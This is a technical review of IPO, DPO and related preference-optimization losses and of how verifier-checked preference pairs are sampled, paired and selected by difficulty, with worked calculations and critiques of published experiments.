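Azar and colleagues tested the two losses on bandit problems, which are choices among a few fixed options with no prompt or text. In the main experiment, the data consisted of three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. The policy consisted of three adjustable numbers, which a softmax turned into probabilities. The team trained it for 18,000 steps at several values of τ and repeated each run ten times.

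DPO always learned to choose A with a probability near 1, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as τ increased. With a uniform reference model, the win rates of A, B and C are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. IPO's exact optimal policy therefore gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.96 for A, 0.03 for B and almost 0 for C.

Azar and colleagues also tested an option, C, that never wins. They report that DPO sends its probability to zero at every τ, while under IPO how far it falls depends on τ. The dataset printed in the paper can't produce this result, because it contains only "A over B" and "B over A", and neither method's loss on those pairs depends on C. The real dataset presumably included a comparison that C lost, in which case the theory predicts the reported behaviour.

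The last experiment used four options with partly circular preferences. Option A beats each of the others 75% of the time. Option B beats one option 99% of the time but loses to the other two 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured A and DPO favoured B. The team attributes DPO's choice to the lopsided 99% result. That explanation is doubtful, because if every pair of options is compared equally often, DPO's loss is lowest when each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Counting a comparison with itself as half a win, A's average is 0.69 and B's is 0.50, so DPO should favour A too. The reported choice may reflect how the team sampled the preferences or ran the training.

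The paper concludes that these experiments are enough to prove IPO better suited to sampled preferences. They do confirm that τ can have no effect on DPO when the data look certain. But they tested a policy with three free parameters, not a language model. Such a policy can reach an extreme optimum that a language model may never approach.

### The same target for every pair

When each pair has one label, IPO gives every pair the same target margin, 1/(2τ), whether the preferred response is slightly better or far better than the other. Correctness pairs can all meet this target at once, because the policy can raise the log-ratios of all correct responses by the same amount.

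Conflicts appear when a dataset also ranks correct responses against each other. In the Countdown example, the short correct response beats the long correct one, and both beat the short wrong one, the same pattern as A, B and C in the bandit experiment. At τ = 0.1, every pair has a target margin of 5. But the margin of the short correct response over the wrong one must equal the sum of the other two margins, so all three can't be 5. The best compromise is 3.3 for the two smaller margins and 6.7 for their sum, so every pair misses its target. The step from the wrong response to the long correct one is then no larger than the step from the long correct response to the short correct one.

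The fixed target also ties the result to the reference model. In an earlier example, the reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability 20 lower than the rejected one. A perfectly trained IPO policy at τ = 0.1 closes only 5 of those 20 units, so it still ranks the pair wrongly. To reverse the order, τ would have to be below 0.025. DPO could in principle reverse it at any β if the label is certain, although Chen and colleagues found that it rarely corrects such pairs in practice. Defenders of IPO can reply that the pull towards the reference model is meant to limit such changes. If the reference model is badly wrong about a pair, the trainer needs a smaller τ or a better reference model.

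Like plain DPO, IPO depends only on the margin and has no term to keep the chosen response likely. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique best policy only if μ can produce every response that the reference model can. In their counterexample, the data compare only two of three possible responses, so the loss fixes the ratio between those two probabilities but doesn't constrain the third. At τ = 0.1, policies with probabilities (0.993, 0.007, 0) and (0.0993, 0.0007, 0.9) both have zero loss. With real language models, the pairs cover a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so the fall in the probability of chosen responses that Razin and colleagues studied remains possible.

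### Two critiques from Amazon

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) raise a more general objection to both methods in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*. They prove that when the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, DPO, IPO or any similar loss can't improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the good ones. These losses depend on the policy only through a comparison with the reference model, and they treat every prompt alike. The margin is 0 everywhere at the start of training, and both DPO and IPO can lower their loss by moving it away from 0, even on prompts where the reference model is already ideal.

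For example, suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With τ = 0.1, IPO's best margin is 1, which moves the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.20. DPO with β = 0.1 moves them to 0.99 and 0.01.

Whether this is a fault depends on which policy counts as ideal. For Hu and his co-authors, the ideal policy reflects the spread of human opinion, and the theorem excludes ideal policies that give any response a probability of 0 or 1. For an arithmetic puzzle, a policy that never gives a wrong answer would be better than one that gives a wrong answer 40% of the time. The objection is stronger when variety among correct answers matters.

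A good method should approach the reference model as the pull towards it grows, and the ideal policy as that pull vanishes. In their critique, Hu and colleagues prove that IPO meets the first requirement even when each pair has only one label, while DPO doesn't, which supports the central claim of the IPO paper. But both methods fail the second requirement, because they put all probability on the most preferred response when the pull vanishes. In a test with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, both converged to the first response alone.

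The derivations of DPO and IPO assume that training can reach any policy, but real training stops early, penalises large weights and uses a model of limited capacity. These constraints keep DPO's margins finite, which partly explains why DPO works better than its optimum suggests. They also break the exact equivalence between DPO and RLHF. In a small simulation, strengthening an added penalty widened the gap between the DPO and RLHF solutions. DPO users can therefore get some of the protection that IPO builds into its loss by stopping training in time, but they have to choose the stopping point by experiment.

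*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) develops the alternative further under the name EXPO. One version replaces the margin with the policy's preference probability, π(chosen) / (π(chosen) + π(rejected)), and trains it towards a weighted average of 1 and the same probability under the reference model. If the weight on the reference model is 0.3 and its preference probability is 0.5, the target is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85. Over many labels, the 1 averages out to the true preference probability, so on average training does not change a policy that already matches both human preferences and the reference model.

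The EXPO experiments used Pythia-2.8B, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations and on film reviews. With GPT-4 as judge, both versions of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO. These tasks are open-ended, like those in the first DPO experiments, so the results give little guidance for correctness pairs.

### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

The formulas in the IPO paper use the probability of a whole response, which means summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the 2024 documentation for the widely used TRL library, says that TRL's IPO loss averages the log-probabilities over the tokens, while its DPO loss sums them. The documentation attributes the averaging to the IPO paper, but the published formulas don't contain it.

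Averaging the log-ratios over tokens instead of summing them changes the meaning of β, which is TRL's name for τ. At β = 0.1, the target gap is 5 in both versions. For a 200-token response, that is a shift of 0.025 per token when the log-ratios are summed, but 5 per token when they are averaged. If the chosen response's tokens already have a typical probability of 0.9, their log-ratios can rise by at most about 0.1 each. Nearly all of the gap must then come from making the rejected response's tokens less likely, by a factor of over 100 on average. For two 200-token responses, the averaged loss at β = 0.1 has the same target as the summed loss at β = 0.0005.

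The log-ratios of long responses tend to vary more, so when they are summed over tokens, squaring the error lets the longest pairs dominate the loss. Averaging over tokens solves this problem, but it also reduces the influence of each token in a long response. In a pair with one response of 200 tokens and one of 2,000, each token in the longer response has a tenth of the influence of a token in the shorter one. A trainer who wants to discourage long responses should know whether the loss uses sums or averages.

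The averaged loss also no longer follows from the ΨPO objective, whose KL penalty applies to whole responses. Chen and colleagues, writing about length-normalised probabilities in general, raise the related difficulty that nobody knows how to sample from them. The model still generates text from its ordinary probabilities.

Hugging Face's 2026 documentation still lists IPO but no longer mentions averaging, and it describes a length-normalised form of DPO as a separate option. Anyone comparing IPO results from different projects therefore has to check the code as well as the value of β.

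### A scan of settings on Countdown

The most direct evidence on how to choose β for a task with checkable answers comes from *Adaptive Curriculum Learning for RLOO on Countdown*, a Stanford student project by Li. Li trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with IPO on a ready-made set of Countdown pairs and varied β, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data). Each model then generated eight answers to each of 50 test prompts. The table leaves out one run that began from a different SFT model.

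| β | Learning rate | Epochs | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | 0.338 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 0.333 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 0.318 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 0.328 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 0.345 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.300 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 0.353 | 0.72 |

Li recommends the last setting and credits the combination of a large β, a small learning rate and longer training. The scan can't separate their effects, because all three changed at once in the best run. When only β changed, 0.2 and 0.3 gave a lower pass@1 than 0.1. A second epoch at β = 0.1 helped a little, and a tenfold increase in the learning rate hurt.

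All the differences are small. Out of 400 answers, the best run got six more correct than the SFT model and 21 more than the worst run. Li trained each setting with only one random seed, so a repeat could easily change the order. The rise in pass@8, which counts prompts solved at least once, is more consistent, since every IPO run solved two to five more of the 50 prompts than the SFT model did. But the runs share the same test prompts and SFT baseline, so they aren't independent confirmations.

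Li also supports the recommendation with training losses, but these aren't comparable across values of β. The run at the recommended β = 0.5 ended with a loss of about 3.1, and an earlier run at β = 0.1 ended at about 22.3, which Li takes as a sign that the β = 0.5 run fitted the data much better. Every margin is 0 at the start, so IPO begins with a loss of 1/(4β²), which is 25 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.5. The loss therefore fell by about a tenth in the β = 0.1 run and roughly tripled in the β = 0.5 run.

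Li reports that the average margin in the recommended run rose smoothly towards its target of 1. This can be consistent with the logged loss if the margins of individual pairs varied widely, with a typical error of about 1.8. That much variation would not be surprising if the log-probabilities were summed, but it would be very surprising if they were averaged. If the logged loss follows the standard formula, training moved the average margin towards its target but left the typical pair further from the target than before.

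The run at β = 0.1 has the opposite problem. Its loss of 22.3 would correspond to margins of about 0.3 if they were all equal, far short of the target of 5. At that distance IPO's limit on the margin has little effect, and the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy moves. As another sign of movement, Li measured the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which is high when many tokens remain plausible. The entropy stayed within 5% of its starting value in the recommended run and fell by about 20% in the run with the high learning rate.

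Li presents the result as evidence against a recipe of small β and high learning rate from the original IPO paper. That paper trained policies with only a few parameters at a learning rate of 0.01, and gives no recipe for language models.

### Online IPO and Nash equilibria

The IPO described so far is offline, because the pairs are fixed before training. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) keeps the IPO loss but samples both responses from the current policy and uses a preference model to label them. A response's win rate then measures how often it beats other responses from the current policy, so the target shifts as the policy improves.

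Online IPO turns training into a game between two copies of the policy. Each player is trained to produce the preferred response, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Calandriello and colleagues prove that this game is at its Nash equilibrium when both players use the policy that minimises the online IPO loss. On average, each update also matches that of self-play, where a policy improves by competing against its current self.

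The difference between online and offline IPO matters when preferences are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the fixed data contain rock 80% of the time, and paper and scissors 10% each. Paper has a win rate of 0.85 against these data, so offline IPO shifts the policy towards paper. Online IPO's solution is the equilibrium of the game, which with a uniform reference model is to play all three equally often. Online DPO does not share the game's solution in general, and with two responses it does so only when judges are evenly split.

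A verifier's rankings of correct over wrong answers contain no cycles. A correct response has a win rate ½ higher than a wrong one against any mixture of responses, including the policy's own. Offline and online IPO therefore have the same optimum on such data if the comparisons cover all possible responses. Fresh samples can still help, because they let the verifier label the current policy's mistakes, which an old dataset may not contain.

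Calandriello and colleagues also propose a compromise, IPO-MD, which samples from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of IPO-MD to train one model to resist attacks written by another. Training curves were stable and similar to those from a DPO loss under nearly the same sampling scheme, which were also stable. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 4.7% of the time with either loss.

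## How are preference pairs built when answers can be checked?

Pang and colleagues, who added the likelihood term to DPO, also set out the usual way of building preference pairs with a verifier.

### The sample-verify-pair procedure

The trainer needs a model, a set of prompts, and a way to check the answer to each prompt.

1. Sample n responses to every prompt from the current model.
2. Run the verifier on each response and split them into correct and wrong ones.
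3. Pair correct responses with wrong ones, up to a cap of K pairs per prompt.
4. Train the model on the pairs, with a frozen copy of the current model as the reference model.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new model.

For GSM8K word problems, Pang and colleagues sampled n = 30 responses per problem and built K = 10 pairs from them. Without a cap on pairs, a problem with 15 correct and 15 wrong responses would supply 225 pairs, and one with 29 correct and one wrong would supply only 29. To form the ten pairs, they went through the correct and wrong responses in parallel, restarting a list whenever it ran out. If 26 of the 30 responses are correct, the pairs contain ten different correct responses, and each of the four wrong ones appears two or three times. *TeaRAG* (2025), a paper on a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, instead pairs each chosen response with a different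 rejected one to keep the pairs varied.

Each round on GSM8K produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. Accuracy rose from 73.1% after the first round to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so fresh samples helped more than extra pairs. The model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, is weak by current standards, so these gains are a poor guide to what a newer model would gain.

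Step 4 replaces the reference model in every round, so the policy can drift further from the original model each time. At IPO's optimum, each round adds 1/(2τ) to the margin of correct over wrong responses, so four rounds at τ = 0.1 allow as much drift as one round at τ = 0.025. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) also resets the reference model each round. To limit the shift within a round, it splits 790,000 mathematics prompts into parts and uses about 160,000 at a time.

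### Prompts with only correct or only wrong samples

A prompt yields a correctness pair only if its samples include both a correct and an incorrect response. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance of this in n independent samples is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability of a correct response | n = 2 | n = 8 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
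| 0.02 or 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model therefore tend to drop out. As the model improves, it gives fewer wrong responses, which leaves fewer pairs. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Pang and colleagues got about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. In later rounds they raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, partly to get more wrong responses.

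They dropped prompts with no wrong response. For GSM8K, they added the human-written solution to the correct responses, so every prompt had at least one. ARC has no written solutions, so they also dropped ARC prompts with no correct response. Online reinforcement learning often uses the same filter. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups of samples that contain both correct and wrong responses, because its method compares each response's score with the group's average, and identical scores provide no training signal.

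Drawing more samples recovers some hard prompts, but *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it also brings in bad data. Human experts rechecked responses that a mathematics verifier had accepted. They judged 28% of these to be false positives when two samples were enough to find both an accepted and a rejected response, and 49% when it took five to eight. The paper's main concern is lucky guesses, where the final answer is right but the reasoning is broken.

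Their alternative, PACE, draws two responses per prompt. If only one is correct, the two form a pair. If both are correct, the trainer drops the prompt. If both are wrong, the model receives its failed attempt with the known answer and writes a corrected solution. The trainer then removes the final answer from the correction and keeps the correction only if the model can derive the right answer from the remaining reasoning. The table gives average percentage accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

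| Responses per prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 21.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 4 | 21.1 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| 8 | 20.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| 16 | 20.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| PACE | 22.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |

Going from 2 to 16 samples took about five times as long per prompt and raised accuracy by at most about one point. It's less clear that the extra samples do harm, because most of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. When Rao and colleagues fixed the number of pairs at 5,000, accuracy stayed between 21.3% and 21.4% regardless of the number of samples. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, with thinking mode off, accuracy did rise, from 33.7% with 2 samples to 36.3% with 16, while PACE reached only 34.1%.

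### Why trainers sample from the model itself

Responses are on-policy if they come from the model being trained. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts responses from a recent version of that model. The main argument for using on-policy responses is that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, which only helps if the model might otherwise produce them. Suppose another model's mistake has a log-probability of −300 under the policy. Lowering it to −320 adds 20 to the margin but doesn't change the policy's output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that a chosen response may also be so unlike the model's own writing that raising its probability doesn't teach the model to reason that way.

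When the two answers in a pair come from different models, they also differ in style. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) compared several sources of pairs for training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It used the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, whose main measure is a length-corrected win rate against a GPT-4 model's answers.

| Source of the pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.2% |
| The model's own responses, ranked by a reward model | 22.8% |
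| Gemma-2-9B only, ranked by a reward model | 24.6% |
| One each from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, ranked by a reward model | 20.0% |
| The same, but Gemma's response always chosen | 10.3% |

In the last case the model learned stylistic habits, such as using emojis, that distinguished Gemma's responses from Mistral's. The DPO data for Olmo 3 follow the same design. The Gemma-only result suggests that taking both responses from one source can matter as much as taking them from the policy. But Llama-2-7B-Chat did clearly better when trained on its own responses than on Gemma's, with win rates of 22.4% and 15.9%.

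In a multilingual experiment in *CroCo* (2026), EuroLLM-9B trained on responses from a smaller model, aya-3B, instead of its own. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, whereas training on its own responses had improved results in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to where the responses came from, not their quality, though one swap between models of different sizes can't fully separate the two.

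On-policy data are not always better. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on both on-policy and off-policy pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval win rate rose by 9.5 points with on-policy pairs and by 3.1 with off-policy pairs. Zephyr-7B, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, gained more from off-policy pairs (12.7 points) than from on-policy pairs (5.6). After that off-policy round, however, a second round added 12.5 points with on-policy pairs and only 3.0 with off-policy pairs. Phi-2, the smallest model, lost 1.6 points with on-policy pairs.

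Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples from other sources and later benefits more from its own. This seems plausible for checkable tasks too, because a model that almost never answers correctly can't supply the chosen responses. A common compromise is to sample a batch of responses from the model before training and mix them with existing pairs.

### Which responses should go into a pair?

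A trainer who has dozens of responses to a prompt still has to choose which two to pair. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice on chat prompts, with scores from a reward model instead of a verifier. The usual rule pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Under this rule, training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval win rate from 23.8% to 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt and to 46.9% with 20, but only to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

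To find out why, the team sampled 200 responses per prompt and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. They picked seven of these responses: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses can be paired in 21 ways, with the higher-scoring response in each pair as the chosen one. The team built a dataset from each pairing and trained four models on each, for a total of 84 training runs.

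The best results usually came from rejecting the response at μ − 2σ and choosing the one at μ + 2σ or the highest. None of the 84 runs made a model worse than it was before training. A repeat with 400 samples per prompt on Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 11 of the pairings and gave these win rates:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
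| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

A preference pair works poorly if its two responses are nearly equal in quality or if it includes the worst response. Among the remaining pairs, the choice matters much less, especially when the preferred response is the best one.

Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss of the pairings whose loss the team tracked, which they interpret as overfitting. They support this with a calculation in which the gap between the two scores grows like 2σ√(2 log n), until the loss is nearly flat. But that calculation puts the reward model's scores into the loss, while DPO uses only which response won. A simpler explanation may be that the worst of 400 responses contains a mistake the model rarely makes, so the model gains little from unlearning it.

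Xiao and colleagues propose pairing the highest-scoring of all n samples, as the chosen response, with the lowest-scoring of 5 random samples, as the rejected one. With this rule, results improved steadily as n rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop after 100 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but for normally distributed scores it averages about μ − 1.2σ, which again suggests that the rejected response's exact position isn't critical. An 80-fold increase in sampling, from 5 samples to 400, raised the win rate only from 45.2% to 49.1%.

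A verifier usually gives a response one of only two scores, so correctness pairs have no equivalent of μ − 2σ. Pang and colleagues' procedure picks wrong responses without ranking them, so most of them are typical mistakes. Picking extremes of something else, such as length, could bring the problem back.

### Measuring the useful difference

A pair teaches the model about every difference between the two responses, including those the trainer doesn't care about. Huang and Goyal's distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) estimates how much of the difference is useful:

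DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here σ is the logistic function, r is the gap between the rewards, e is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. With rewards of 1 and 0, the numerator is 0.231, so DCRM is 0.014 if e = 10 and p = 5, and 0.0005 if e = 400 and p = 40.

Across datasets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to select pairs from existing pools of responses. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's own responses, choosing the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the widest reward gap raised the model's win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. Llama-2-7B-Chat gained almost nothing, perhaps because its responses were already very similar.

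All correctness pairs have the same reward gap, so DCRM would select the correct and wrong responses that are most similar. When Huang and Goyal selected chat pairs by similarity alone, Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%. That result may not apply to correctness pairs, because the most similar chat responses are often equally good, whereas a correctness pair always contains one correct and one wrong response.

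*Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (Diwan, Ergen and colleagues, 2025) recommends nearly the opposite, which is to keep only pairs whose average log-probabilities per token differ widely under the reference model. Trained on 31% of the pairs in a public chat dataset, selected this way, Llama-3-8B scored 7.80 on the MT-Bench benchmark, compared with 7.40 when trained on all of them. Two other models gained less than 0.2. The filter helped because pairs with a wide probability gap in that dataset also differed clearly in quality. A verifier already guarantees the difference in quality, so this reason for preferring wide gaps mostly disappears.

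### What near-identical pairs fail to teach

The most similar pairs of responses differ only in the final answer. Stanford students tried such pairs on Countdown. Their Qwen2.5-0.5B model proposed one operation at a time, and a solver program reported whether the target could still be reached. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 0.65 on 100 problems.

The model often reached the target but then wrote the answer incorrectly. Given the numbers 90, 63, 58 and 52 and a target of 21, it found 90 − 58 = 32, 52 + 32 = 84 and 84 − 63 = 21. It then answered 52 + 32 − 63, although 32 is not one of the given numbers.

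To correct this, the students generated 2,000 pairs in which both responses contained the same successful search. The chosen response ended with the full expression, and the rejected one ended with only the last operation, such as 84 − 63. During DPO the loss quickly fell below one millionth, but the errors were as frequent as before and the score dropped to 0.50.

The students suspect that the responses were too similar. Both responses in a pair began with the same search, and the probability of each token depends only on the text before it, so the search contributes equally to both log-ratios and cancels out of the margin in the loss. The pairs could therefore teach the model only about writing the final answer, not about searching.

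It is less obvious why they failed to teach even that. At the students' β of 0.25, such a low loss requires a margin of more than 40, so the model could easily tell the responses apart. The problem is more likely that the rejected answers came from a script and didn't match the model's own mistakes. A model can learn to avoid 84 − 63, which has only two numbers, and still write 52 + 32 − 63. The score may also have fallen because the chosen responses lost probability, as Razin and colleagues observed with similar pairs.

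Similar pairs can work when they contain the model's own errors. In PACE, the text embeddings of the corrected and failed solutions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. When Rao and colleagues replaced the failed solutions with random wrong ones, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 22.2% to 19.8%. The original pairs also differed in the reasoning, where the mistake occurred, not just in the last line.

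### Equally good responses

Thirty responses to one prompt form 435 possible pairs. If 20 of the responses are correct, 235 of those pairs are ties between two correct or two wrong responses. Trainers usually discard ties, and adding them to plain DPO as if one response had won hurts performance. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They made one pair from the best and worst translations and another from the two with the closest scores. Adding the near-ties lowered translation quality and kept the policy closer to the reference model. The same happened with summaries.

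The team then replaced the Bradley-Terry model with older formulas that allow ties. In the version by Rao and Kupper, from 1967, the probabilities are

P(chosen wins) = σ(βh − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) × σ(βh − α) × σ(−βh − α)

where α sets how often ties occur. The team set e^α = 3, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. At βh = 3, the chosen response wins with probability 0.87, loses with probability 0.02 and ties with probability 0.11. For a pair labelled as a tie, the loss is −log P(tie), which is lowest at a margin of 0. With this loss, training on clear pairs and near-ties together performed about as well as plain DPO on the clear pairs alone, and the policy moved less far from the reference model.

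In theory, the margin between two correct responses should also be 0. If the reward is 1 for every correct response, the best policy multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, which leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. A trainer can aim for this without a new loss by including each tied pair twice, once in each order. The average IPO loss is then h² + 1/(4τ²), and both it and the average DPO loss are lowest at h = 0. The translation and summary experiments used each near-tie in only one order, so they didn't test this option.

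A trainer can also break ties with a second criterion, such as cost when both responses are correct. To rank wrong Countdown answers, the Stanford students tried using distance from the target. Their model's score rose from about 0.70 to 0.72, which they considered inconclusive. Distance is a questionable criterion in this puzzle, because an expression that equals 97 may have nothing in common with one that equals 98.

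## Do hard examples help or harm the training?

Either a prompt or a pair of answers can be hard. A prompt is hard if the current model rarely answers it correctly. A pair is hard if the model ranks it wrongly or barely ranks it correctly, which can happen even when the prompt is easy. For example, a model may solve a Countdown puzzle nine times in ten and still rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Trainers choose prompts before sampling answers and choose pairs afterwards.

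### How to measure difficulty

The usual measure of a prompt's difficulty is its solve rate, the share of sampled responses that are correct. A few samples give only a rough estimate. If a model solves a prompt half the time, three samples will all be wrong one time in eight.

The usual measures of how hard a pair is start from βh, the margin times β, called the implicit reward gap. Every margin is 0 when training starts, so measuring the gap requires a model that has already had some preference training.

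In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) define a pair's learned step as the earliest training step after which the gap stays above 0.4. They tracked 300 held-out pairs across 40 runs, training each of four models on ten random subsets of the data. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run.

Checking every pair after every step takes a lot of compute, so the team used validation loss instead. They split the data randomly into halves, trained a model with DPO on each half, and computed its DPO loss on the other half. They did this for three random splits and averaged the three losses for each pair. This average correlated with the average learned step at about 0.93. Response length and the scores of a separate reward model were poor substitutes, because easy and hard pairs overlapped heavily on both.

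Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, avoid this extra training by computing the gap with a public DPO model and its SFT checkpoint. They then train a different model on the pairs they select. On one dataset, the whole procedure took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on all the pairs.

Validation loss is the DPO loss, which falls whenever the gap rises. If both are computed with the same model, the pairs with the highest validation loss are exactly those with the smallest gap.

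### Spending samples on prompts of middling difficulty

In *HS-STAR*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied which mathematics problems deserve the most samples. To measure difficulty accurately, they drew 100 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-3B. They called a problem easy if its solve rate was above 87.5%, too hard if it was below 12.5%, and a boundary problem otherwise. DPO on pairs from only the easy problems, or only the too-hard ones, did much worse than DPO on pairs from all the problems. Using only boundary problems did 0.2 points better than using all of them.

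Drawing 100 samples per problem costs too much in practice, so their method, HS-STaR, uses a cheaper estimate. With an average budget of eight samples per problem, it works like this:

1. Draw three responses to every problem and check the answers.
2. Score the reasoning with a process reward model, a network that rates each step. A response gets the score of its worst step.
3. Set a problem aside as easy if all three answers are correct and the average score is above 0.15. Set it aside as too hard if all three are wrong and the average is below 0.65.
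4. Divide the remaining samples among the other problems.

Each round uses 7,500 problems and has 37,500 samples left after the first step. If 2,500 of the problems count as boundary problems, each of those gets 15 more samples. The trainer then pairs correct responses with wrong ones and runs DPO.

After three rounds, HS-STaR beat uniform sampling on four models by 0.8 to 2.2 points, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the results on Qwen2.5-7B when the extra samples went to other groups of problems.

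| Problems that got the extra samples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, equally | 45.7% |
| Easy | 44.2% |
| Too hard | 42.2% |
| Boundary and too hard | 46.0% |
| Boundary and easy | 47.2% |
| Boundary | 47.5% |

Measuring difficulty from 100 samples gave an accuracy of 47.9%, so using the lower-compute estimate instead lost little accuracy. Without the process reward model's scores, accuracy was 46.8%. The comparison with uniform sampling counts only generated responses, not the compute used to run the process reward model.

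The gain may come from having more pairs rather than better ones. Xiong and colleagues pair correct samples with wrong ones until either group runs out. Eight samples yield an average of 2.9 pairs at a solve rate of 0.5 but only 0.4 at a solve rate of 0.05. In the test on Qwen2.5-3B, dropping all but the boundary problems gained only 0.2 points. The gain was larger when the team also moved the dropped problems' samples to the boundary problems. Rao and colleagues found that hard prompts also bring in more lucky guesses.

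### Two opposed results on hard pairs

Gao and colleagues conclude that pairs beyond a model's capacity harm training. Their method, Selective DPO, drops the pairs with the highest validation loss and trains on the rest from easy to hard. Qi and colleagues conclude that pairs with small gaps teach the most, so they keep only those. Both groups used UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 chat pairs, and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

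| | Selective DPO | Selection by smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept | Easiest 50% | Hardest 10% |
| Model that measures difficulty | Copies of the model to be trained | A public DPO model based on Llama-3-8B |
| Models trained | Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, after SFT | Tulu 3 8B, after SFT |
| Win rate with all pairs | 15.1% and 18.2% | 18.4% |
| Win rate with selected pairs | 27.1% and 24.9% | 18.4% |

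The gains from Selective DPO are large, though Gao and colleagues took the DPO baselines from an earlier paper and note that their method tends to produce longer responses. Their own controlled runs support the main finding. On four models and two datasets, performance rose while training moved through the easier pairs and fell when it reached the hardest ones. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as sorting them by difficulty, so most of the benefit came from leaving hard pairs out.

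To test the role of capacity, they trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on a smaller, cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs, sorted from easy to hard. They ran each size ten times and fitted a curve to the win rate over training. The curve peaked after 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. Since the pairs came in a fixed order, a later peak could also mean that larger models benefit from more training steps. A test on Mistral-7B counts somewhat against this, because changing the learning rate did not delay the decline.

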